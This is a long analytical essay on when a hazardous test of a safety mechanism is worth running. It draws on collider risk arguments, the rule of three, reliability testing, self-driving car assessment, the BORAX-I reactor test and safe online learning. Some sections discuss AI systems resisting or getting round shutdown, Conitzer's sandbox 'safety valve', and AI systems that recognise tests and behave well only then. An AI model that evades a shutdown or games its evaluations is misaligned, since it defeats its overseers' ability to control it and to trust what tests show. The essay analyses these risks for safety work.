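Suppose experts argue that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the total risk, while the case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion. The total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the experts' estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

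With these numbers, lowering the original estimate would barely change the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of black holes at the LHC, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If his argument had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the same 1 in 100 chance of disaster if flawed, the total risk would still be 1 in 100,000.

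When experts put a risk at one in a billion, doubt about their argument is more reason to raise the estimate than to lower it, because the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. If their estimate were a middling probability, the same doubt could just as well mean that the risk is lower than they think.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work goes wrong. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

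None of these examples closely matches a safety review by a team of physicists. Most rounding errors leave the conclusion standing, and physicists assessing a possible global catastrophe have more time than a nurse on a ward. But many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. The argument in the RHIC paper by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw overall. The exact figure is open to argument, but it would have to be too high by a factor of more than a million for the true chance to be as small as one in a billion. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, adds that scientists routinely ignore ideas with a 1 per cent chance of being right. That habit is fine in everyday research, but when a global catastrophe is at stake, he calls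 even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high".

Rechecking the arithmetic won't find every flaw in an estimate, because the mistake may lie in the model or the underlying theory. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. When Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, the theory itself was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

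The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 in their example, which makes the total ten times smaller than it is here. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous, and people may still have other good reasons to think it safe. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, their bound was lower than the original. A strangelet disaster also requires several speculative things to be true at once, so someone could give up the cosmic-ray argument and still think the disaster very improbable.

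Ord and colleagues want people to argue for a low probability of disaster given a flaw, not just assume it. In their LHC example, if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a flaw in the safety report was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overbold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

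The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that doesn't share its weaknesses. The LHC study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano contains three arguments. Several physical theories imply that a small black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the earth, which has survived. If both arguments failed, a black hole able to consume the earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

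In the worked example, a second, independent argument with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw would cut the chance that both are flawed to one in a million, and the chance of disaster to about 1 in 90 million. But real arguments often share assumptions. If the second had a 1 in 10 chance of failing whenever the first did, the chance of disaster would fall only to about one in a million. Kent warns that this problem applies to RHIC, because the reasoning from the Moon and stars draws on the same theories it is meant to support.

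### Does this make every experiment look dangerous?

No argument is certain, so the formula never gives a probability of exactly zero, and a large enough loss can make any remaining probability look unacceptable. Häggström suggests that even crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A method that would rule out crossing a street for that reason is flawed.

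Ord and colleagues reply with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe a mechanism for disaster, however speculative, that operates only if someone switches the machine on.

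This reply works for pencils but is less helpful for cases in between, because an imaginative critic can think of some mechanism for almost any new experiment. If the critic also chooses the chance of disaster given a flaw, the formula will give a frightening answer, so that number needs evidence as much as the others do. Kent also concedes that an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, which would be a reason to run it. The objection is weakest when the starting estimate is not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI, where people claim probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny.

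Small doubts about an analysis make little difference to the model's base case, because q is already 1 in 100. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw so bad that the true q is 1 raises q only from 0.010 to 0.011. If the chance of such a flaw is 5 per cent, however, q rises to about 0.06, and the test goes from a gain of 0.394 to a loss of 0.076. A developer who trusts the estimate of q a little too much could therefore run a test that is not worth its risk.

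## How much does a passed test prove?

Even with a good estimate of the test hazard, a test is worth running only if a pass makes it reasonable to rely on the mechanism. In the base case it does, because a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, and relying on the mechanism is better than shelving it whenever that chance is below 1 in 1,001. This assumes that the test catches 95 per cent of faults. Whether a real test catches that many depends on how long it runs and how closely it resembles real use.

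### The rule of three

Suppose an engineer triggers an automatic shutdown 300 times and it works every time. It might still fail occasionally. If it fails in a proportion r of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. A value of r becomes implausible if it gives less than, say, a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. The highest value that remains plausible therefore satisfies

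(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the shutdown fails in no more than about 1 per cent of runs. Showing that it fails no more than once in a million would take about three million clean runs, or nearly six years at one a minute. (The 95 per cent is not the probability that r is below 3/n. It means that if r were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance.)

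Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that people who treat this limit as an estimate may overestimate how common a side effect is. The opposite mistake is to treat a clean record as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, since a trial can also record no harm because nobody noticed it.

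The same arithmetic can supply the model's values for d and q. Suppose a faulty shutdown fails in 1 of every 100 runs, and 1 in 100 of those failures would turn into a catastrophe. If the testers plan 300 runs and stop at the first failure, the detection power (d) is about 0.95 and the test hazard (q) is just under 0.01, as in the base case. If a faulty shutdown fails only once in 1,000 runs, it could still eventually cause the catastrophe in use, but the same 300 runs would catch such a fault only 26 per cent of the time. A pass would then not justify relying on the shutdown.

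### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers often face a stricter target than one in a million. The best-known requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this isn't excessive, because a system that only just met it would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. They ask whether anyone could show that software meets such a target.

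They considered the best result a test can give, which is no failures at all. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it will run for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 114 years. A short test can support a strong claim only if there were already strong grounds for the claim. In one example, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to believe more or less from the start that the software will last a million.

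Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as a test goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause one. In one military-style command and control system, testing up to the 130th failure took almost 12 times as long as testing up to the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure was less than four times as long. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the tester can't simply carry over confidence from before the repair.

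Littlewood and Strigini accept that other kinds of evidence help, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. If someone starts with no opinion about a company's methods and learns that they have produced ten ultra-reliable products out of ten, the chance that the next product will be ultra-reliable is still only 11 in 12. Having separate teams write two versions of a program gives less protection than one might hope, because both versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software, and the real machine and its surroundings may not match that description.

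Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made far more simulated test runs possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. If the simulator contains a mistake, even ten million runs on it will all contain the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect about it.

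### Adding prior evidence without overstating it

If testing alone is not enough, assessors must decide how much credit to give the evidence they had beforehand. A full Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so many numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the few beliefs that people can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars.

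Suppose a company wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about one every 92 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, this takes 275 million miles without a death, the same figure as in a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. But suppose the engineers aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and before any road tests they are 90 per cent confident that they succeeded. The least favourable assumption consistent with this belief is that the cars either just meet the design goal or are just worse than human drivers, because a car that barely fails is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. Driving 69 million miles without a death would cut the probability that the cars are worse than human drivers from 10 per cent to about 5, which is enough for 95 per cent confidence.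 Engineers who began with only 10 per cent confidence in their design would need 476 million miles, well over the RAND figure.

A strong prior belief can replace about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs good evidence of its own. It also limits what the engineers can conclude from the driving. However far the cars drive without a death, the engineers can't conclude that the cars are safer than the design goal, because nothing they believed at the start supports that claim.

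Being cautious is also trickier than it looks. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail in two ways: by intervening when it doesn't need to, or by not intervening when it should. Suppose the monitor fails once after a long clean record. If the log shows only that it failed, the worst-case method gives a number of further clean runs that would restore the assessor's confidence. If the log also shows which kind of failure it was, an assessor with the same starting beliefs may have to conclude that no number of clean runs is enough. Those beliefs leave open the possibility that a good monitor never fails in that particular way, so a single failure of that kind could mean that the monitor is bad. The vaguer log therefore gives the more optimistic answer, even to someone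 who uses it cautiously. (An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure does not have this problem.)

### When use differs from the test

All these figures assume that the mechanism will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from measurements in another.

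Zhao and colleagues quantify this problem. Suppose the cars have driven their 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to move them to a second. If the engineers are certain that the cars will be at least as safe there, they need no further tests. If they are only 99 per cent confident, they need 19 million more miles without a death in the new city. At 80 per cent they need 170 million, which is more than the first city required, because their strong belief in the design applied to the first city and for the second they have only the weaker belief that the cars will be no less safe. At 10 per cent or less, the method does not support the claim at all. The same figures apply if the company stays in the first city and installs a new version of the software.

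AI developers have a similar problem when they test a safety mechanism on a weak system and want to rely on it for a stronger one. They may have good reason to expect the new conditions to be harder.

### A safety valve for highly capable AI

The problem is especially clear in a proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. A common worry about capable AI systems is that they will resist being switched off, since a system that is off can't achieve its goal. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores making shutdown the system's main goal, with useful work as a second goal for when it can't achieve the first.

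The system runs inside an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment that the designers deliberately make rather weak. Just outside it is a button that turns the system off. The designers surround both with an outer sandbox, which they make as strong as they can. Any ability dangerous enough to worry them should also be enough to escape the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down when the system visits it, so a system that gained free access to the internet could turn itself off. To guard against a system that manipulates people, they could set puzzles about what other people are thinking and open the inner sandbox when the system solves them. These puzzles should be easier than manipulating someone. A weak system would then keep working, while a dangerous one would shut itself down.

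Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions, which he calls rather strong:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a lesser set that is already enough to reach the button.
- Developers will try a system between those two levels before they try a dangerous one.
- That system will press the button immediately.
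- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Suppose a developer tests the valve on a weak system, which stays in the inner sandbox and does its work. This could happen whether the valve is sound or faulty, because the system is too weak to reach the button. The developer could make the test more informative by giving the system the button. If the system pressed it, that would show that the button works and that this system has the intended goal, but a stronger system might not have that goal. Conitzer notes that training can produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but doesn't do so in situations outside the developers' evaluation. The test also wouldn't show that the puzzles are easier than manipulating people, since the weak system may be unable to do either.

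The most useful test would be on a system just capable enough to escape the inner sandbox but not yet dangerous. Such a system may never exist if abilities improve in large jumps. Even if one does, passing the test means that the system shuts itself down, which gives its owner a reason to strengthen the sandbox and try again. Conitzer says that doing this immediately would make the failsafe pointless, and warns that the proposal should not give anyone false confidence.

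In the model, even a small difference between the weak system and the strong one can make the expected value of relying on the mechanism after a passed test negative. Suppose testing on the weak system is harmless (q = 0) and catches 95 per cent of the faults that can appear there. If 6 per cent of possible faults appear only in the strong system, overall detection power falls to 0.893, and relying on the mechanism after a pass has an expected value of −0.08. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and argues that safe tests cannot represent the dangerous conditions at all.

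### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the fault in a shutdown is that the AI system can get round it, and that in half of all tests the system recognises the test and so doesn't try. Detection power then falls from 0.95 to 0.475. A pass lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 100 to only about 1 in 190, which is still too high to justify relying on the shutdown, so running the test loses 0.101, as it did when detection power was 0.80.

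One half is an illustrative figure, and the true rate will depend on the system and on how realistic the test is. But in the base case, testing stops being worthwhile if a faulty system recognises more than about 1 in 24 tests and behaves well in those.

Repeating the test may not help. The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, but if the same clue reveals the test each time, a system that behaves well in the first run will behave well in all 300, and the series proves little more than a single run. If systems instead had an independent chance of recognising each test, four tests would catch about 92 per cent of faulty systems, although four live tests are also more hazardous than one. To benefit from repetition, developers therefore have to vary the tests in ways that affect whether the system recognises them, and they may not know what those ways are.

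### What people do after a pass

A pass can also do harm by encouraging people to take bigger risks. In the base case, a pass justifies relying on the mechanism as long as the possible loss is less than about 2,000 times the benefit. Suppose the developer of an AI system takes the pass as permission to run a more powerful system, with twice the benefit and five times the possible loss. Even if the shutdown works equally well on the new system, relying on it has an expected value of about −0.5.

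The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, turn this kind of effect into a general argument against AI safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

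- AI is certain to fail at some point. (By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

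"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" concludes that we should not provide AI safety measures. It presents this as a puzzle, since the conclusion seems highly implausible and anyone who rejects it has to decide which premise to give up. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous later. But a passed test could make a later failure worse if it led developers to build stronger systems.

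Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant 1 per cent annual chance of failure makes failure practically certain in the long run, whereas a 10 per cent chance that halves every year adds up to only about 19 per cent over all future years. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. Safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and equipment, and it needs ever finer control as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. If AI became equally good at protecting people and harming them, chance fluctuations would still make it better at harming them at some point.

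These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe, but they don't show that failure is certain, and the argument is much weaker if it isn't. Suppose a safety measure has a 20 per cent chance of permanently preventing the failure, but makes it 10 per cent worse if it does happen. Expected harm then falls by 12 per cent. The argument would work only if delaying the failure made it much worse. Cappelen and colleagues think this is possible, since the damage from increasingly powerful AI may have no upper limit.

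Another reply targets the second premise by proposing to soften the fall, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures depend on the same fallible people and may delay the failure until it is worse. They concede that some measures both prevent and soften falls, such as handles on the rock that the climber can grab on the way down, and that these could be a great idea. A shutdown that can stop an AI system after it has begun to do damage seems closer to a handle than to chalk.

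Critics can also object to judging everything by the first failure. A bad fall may teach the climber more than a mild one, and AI may do enough good before it fails to make up for the failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is wrong for one climb, it is wrong for every later one, and that counting on the benefits of AI is a gamble. They have more trouble with a case of their own, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it is obviously right to save 2,000 lives. They agree, but doubt that AI is like this case, because an early disaster might make people more careful, and systems that seem safe might attract money that brings a worse disaster forward. The answer therefore depends on how people would react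 to an early disaster, which the four premises don't settle.

Halting AI development is also a safety measure, but it works differently from chalk. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objected that the paper overlooks halting, even though it is the central measure that people such as Yudkowsky want. The objection is a little unfair, because the paper's conclusion mentions a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence. In a separate paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four ways humanity might survive AI, two of which involve a plateau in its development. Still, the commenter is right that the argument can't apply to all safety measures. A lasting halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful before its first failure, so the third premise is false of it. Someone who accepts the other premises should want the climber to come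 down, which in the model means shelving both the mechanism and the activity that needs it. The third premise would be true of a temporary halt if development then resumed and the first failure came at a higher level of power.

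## Can a test be designed so that its failure is survivable?

An owner who doesn't want to shelve a mechanism can try to make its test less dangerous. Testing at a smaller scale, under a lower load or in isolation from the outside world reduces the test hazard, q, but usually also reduces the detection power, d. If a developer tests an automatic shutdown on a computer with no network connection, the AI system can't copy itself elsewhere, but the developer doesn't find out whether the shutdown would have prevented that.

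In the base case, a gentler test is worth using only if it loses little detection power. Reducing q from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 0.09 to the value of the test, while losing one percentage point of d subtracts about 0.1. The gain is larger when the original test is very hazardous. Reducing q from 0.10 to 0.01, for example, adds 0.855.

### The BORAX-I experiment

Isolation can sometimes lower q without lowering d, because distance protects people without making the failure milder. In July 1954, engineers relied on distance when they deliberately destroyed the BORAX-I nuclear reactor in the Idaho desert.

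Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, had built the reactor to test a safety mechanism with no moving parts. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Imagining the Worst* (2024), the conventional wisdom was that steam bubbles would make a water-cooled reactor behave erratically. Samuel Untermyer of Argonne thought they would shut it down. In this type of reactor, water slows the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction should die away when steam pushes the water out of the core. At Chernobyl, steam had the opposite effect. If Untermyer was right, the reactor would survive a surge in power without help from operators or automatic controls.

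In more than 200 experiments over 14 months, the team started power surges, for example by suddenly ejecting a control rod, and let the steam stop them. They began with mild surges and, as Dietrich explains in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, increased them in steps that they expected to be safe based on previous results. The chain reaction stopped every time before the fuel melted, although the strongest surges of 1953 threw water about 30 feet into the air and bent the fuel plates.

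By 1954 Argonne was about to replace BORAX-I, so destroying it would be a small loss. The team decided to eject a stronger control rod, and expected that doing so would just begin to melt the fuel. They predicted the surge would release about 80 megawatt-seconds of energy and melt about 4 per cent of the fuel plates.

They also prepared for a worse result by controlling the reactor from a trailer half a mile away and letting nobody go closer. Walter Zinn, who led Argonne, told the Atomic Energy Commission that in the worst imaginable case they would have to close the immediate site for some weeks to decontaminate it. On 21 July the meteorologist called off the test because the wind was blowing the wrong way. The next morning it was blowing towards uninhabited desert, and drivers warmed up buses in case people had to leave.

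The surge released about 135 megawatt-seconds, almost 70 per cent more than the team had predicted, and melted most of the core. The explosion burst the steel tank, threw a 2,200-pound control mechanism about 30 feet into the air and scattered fuel for 200 to 300 feet. Nobody at the trailer received a significant dose of radiation. About two hours later the wind reversed, and that afternoon a monitor at the testing station's central buildings measured about five times the normal background level. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, a government list, gives the cause of the accident as "Estimate of expected excursion too low".

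The prediction was badly wrong, but half a mile was still far enough away. In the model's terms, q was close to zero even though the reactor was almost certain to fail, because a failure there would not have been a catastrophe. Zinn's worst case was slightly optimistic too. The contamination made further experiments at the site impractical, so the team salvaged some equipment, buried the rest and set up the next reactor about 200 yards away.

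Dietrich attributes the wrong prediction to extrapolation from very few earlier measurements. With the 1954 results included, the energy of the final surge roughly fit the pattern of the milder ones. The explosion was harder to explain, because nobody had measured what happens when so much metal melts in cold water within about a hundredth of a second. Steam alone might have caused it, or the aluminium in the fuel plates might have reacted chemically with the water. Dietrich could not determine which, but thought the test had probably taught the team more than the milder surge they had planned would have.

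Distance is also more dependable than a plan to stop in time. In November 1955, Zinn's team shut off the coolant to another Idaho reactor, EBR-I, and disconnected its automatic shutdown to study how it behaved as it heated up. They planned to stop the reaction by hand, but an assistant misunderstood the operator and inserted a slow control rod instead of a fast one, and part of the core melted.

### A small test before a large one

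Few owners can put half a mile of desert around a full test, but they may be able to run a smaller test first and go on to the full one only if the mechanism passes.

Suppose the only realistic test has q = 0.10 and d = 0.95, with the other values as in the base case. Running it alone is worth −0.461. A small test is also available, with q = 0.001, d = 0.6 and a running cost of 0.001. The small test is not worth running alone either, because the chance of a fault after a pass would still be about 1 in 250, so the owner would shelve the mechanism anyway and lose 0.011.

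Running the small test and then the full one is worth about 0.399. The chance that the mechanism is faulty, the small test does no harm and the small test misses the fault is 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.003996. The rest of the calculation is:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost of the small test | 0.001 | −0.0010 |
| Catastrophe in the small test | 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000 | −0.0100 |
| Running cost of the full test, after a pass | 0.994 × 0.001 | −0.0010 |
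| Catastrophe in the full test | 0.003996 × 0.10 × 1,000 | −0.3996 |
| Relying on a faulty mechanism that passed both | 0.003996 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 1,000 | −0.1798 |
| Benefit of a sound mechanism | 0.99 × 1 | 0.9900 |
| Total | | 0.3986 |

The small test helps because it removes most of the faulty mechanisms before they can do harm in the full test, which cuts the full test's expected loss from 1 to 0.4. The order matters for the same reason. If the owner ran the full test first, just as few faults would escape both tests, but the sequence would lose 0.192.

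The calculation assumes that the full test is no less likely than usual to find a fault that the small test missed. But both tests may miss the same faults. The small test misses 40 per cent of faults and the full test misses 5 per cent. If the small test also misses all of that 5 per cent, the full test will miss one in eight of the faults that reach it, rather than one in 20. The sequence is then worth only 0.129. With a slightly weaker full test (d = 0.90), the sequence would be worth 0.219 if the misses were independent, but −0.321 if they overlapped completely.

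The calculation also makes an assumption that can matter even more, that the faults that escape the small test are no more dangerous than the others. Suppose that every fault that would cause a catastrophe in the full test also escapes the small one. Such faults make up 10 per cent of all faults but a quarter of those that reach the full test. Passing the small test therefore makes the full test no safer, and the sequence loses 0.171, so the owner would do better not to start it.

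Something similar happened in SPERT, a later programme of reactor safety tests in Idaho. McCardell, who reported the results for Phillips Petroleum, which ran the tests, describes a series of increasingly large power surges. Two of them melted small parts of the core, and nothing else unusual happened. The final surge melted about 35 per cent of the core, and a sudden rise in pressure helped to destroy all of it. The earlier tests had given no sign of this pressure rise. Idaho National Laboratory says that BORAX-I had already revealed what people later called the "threshold effect".

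A small test is therefore most useful if it finds the faults that would make the full test dangerous, even if it misses many others. If it caught only 40 per cent of faults, including all the dangerous ones, the sequence would be worth 0.678.

### Learning when one mistake is final

Staged testing depends on learning about a dangerous situation from safer ones. Computer scientists study a similar problem in online learning, the theory of programs that improve while they act. Most of these programs try every kind of action and keep what works, which is reasonable only if they can recover from any mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of two actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The program can't find out which is which without choosing one, and a live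 test with q = 1 has the same defect.

The learner therefore needs another source of information. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give it a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI one. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation x and either chooses an action y or asks the mentor, who shows it the action m(x) that the mentor would take. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, so the probability of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Its regret is

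R = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also assume that the mentor's advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and K is a fixed number that limits how quickly the advice gets worse with distance.

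Even with this assumption, the learner can't safely ask less and less often in every setting. Let Q be the expected number of questions. If Q/T → 0 as T grows, then in the worst case the expected value of R approaches 1 even when the mentor never causes a catastrophe, which means the learner is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. Suppose K = 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 100 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 99 per cent of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. A wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but after about half a million of them, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

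The learner can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough. In the second theorem, the learner knows a class of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that includes the mentor's. One measure of how complex the class is, its VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of situations in which the policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. If this number is finite and no small group of situations is too likely to come up, a learner can achieve both R → 0 and Q/T → 0 in expectation. (A stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, is enough even if an adversary picks the situations one at a time.)

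The learner favours policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. Before acting, it asks for help unless the mentor has already taken the same action in a similar situation. The learner therefore makes few mistakes, and each adds little risk because the mentor did the same thing in similar circumstances.

Plaut and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to learners that must also earn rewards and whose actions can permanently limit what they can do later. The number of questions and the total reward lost relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than T. But if describing a situation takes n numbers, the guaranteed limit on questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With n = 10, the limit on questions per round would fall by only about half over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The method must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody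 yet knows how to do.

The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application, which in the model means shelving.

### Learning with the option to do nothing

A new mechanism may have no mentor, because nobody has handled one like it before. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. In each round, the learner sees a situation x and either abstains, which is worth 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which is worth r(x). This reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy is known to work at x = 0, and the distance from 0 measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Similar situations have similar rewards, so that |r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for some constant K. The learner gets a noisy measurement of the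 reward only when it commits.

Regret is the difference between what the learner earns and what it would have earned by making the better choice in every round. If every situation is at distance T from 0, no method can guarantee that expected regret grows more slowly than T. To prove this, Liaw and Plaut compare a good world, where r(x) = 1 everywhere, with a bad one, where r(x) = 1 − K‖x‖. If K = 1 and T = 1,000, committing earns 1 each time in the good world and −999 in the bad one. A learner that never commits gives up 1,000 in the good world, and one that commits even once loses 999 in the bad world. The learner can't tell which world it is in until it commits, so it can't be sure of avoiding both losses.

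Trying can still be reasonable. If the good world has a probability of 99 per cent, committing once and continuing only if it goes well has an expected value of about 980, ignoring the noise. The theorem concerns what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, whereas expected value weighs outcomes by their probability. Trying looks attractive here because a good first result leads to 999 more gains, while in the base case the whole benefit is only 1.

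If familiar situations do come up, a cautious learner can get close to the best possible result. The method of Liaw and Plaut commits only within a distance of about ln T from 0. It divides this region into small cubes and stops committing in any cube where the results show that committing does harm. Outside the region it always abstains. If the situations are independent draws from one distribution, its expected regret is at most of the order of

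(K + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise and n is again the number of dimensions. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution, both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches 0.

The method resembles a rule for staged tests that allows something new only if it is close enough to what already works for a failure to be survivable. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so a single attempt could lose no more than about 14K. But successful attempts near the edge of the region don't expand it, as they would in a staged series of tests. Liaw and Plaut suggest such expansion as a possible improvement. They also acknowledge that later gains can make up for any loss in their model if T is large enough. That isn't true of a catastrophe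 in the strict sense, because there are no later rounds.

All these guarantees depend on a limit, K, on how quickly the consequences can change between situations. A staged series of tests depends on a similar assumption whenever people treat passing one test as a reason to run the next. If a developer tests a shutdown on a series of ever more capable AI systems, for example, the results are useful only if a small increase in capability doesn't make a system much better at getting round the shutdown. In the reactor tests, the energy of the surges grew fairly predictably, but the explosive pressure did not. Nobody had measured that pressure under such conditions, so nobody at BORAX-I could have given a reliable K for it, but the half-mile between the reactor and the trailer protected the team without one.

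## When is it better to wait than to test?

An owner who can't make a live test survivable can postpone it until people know more. Waiting leaves the owner free to run the test later or shelve the mechanism for good, but it postpones the benefits, and it is pointless if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

### Quasi-option value

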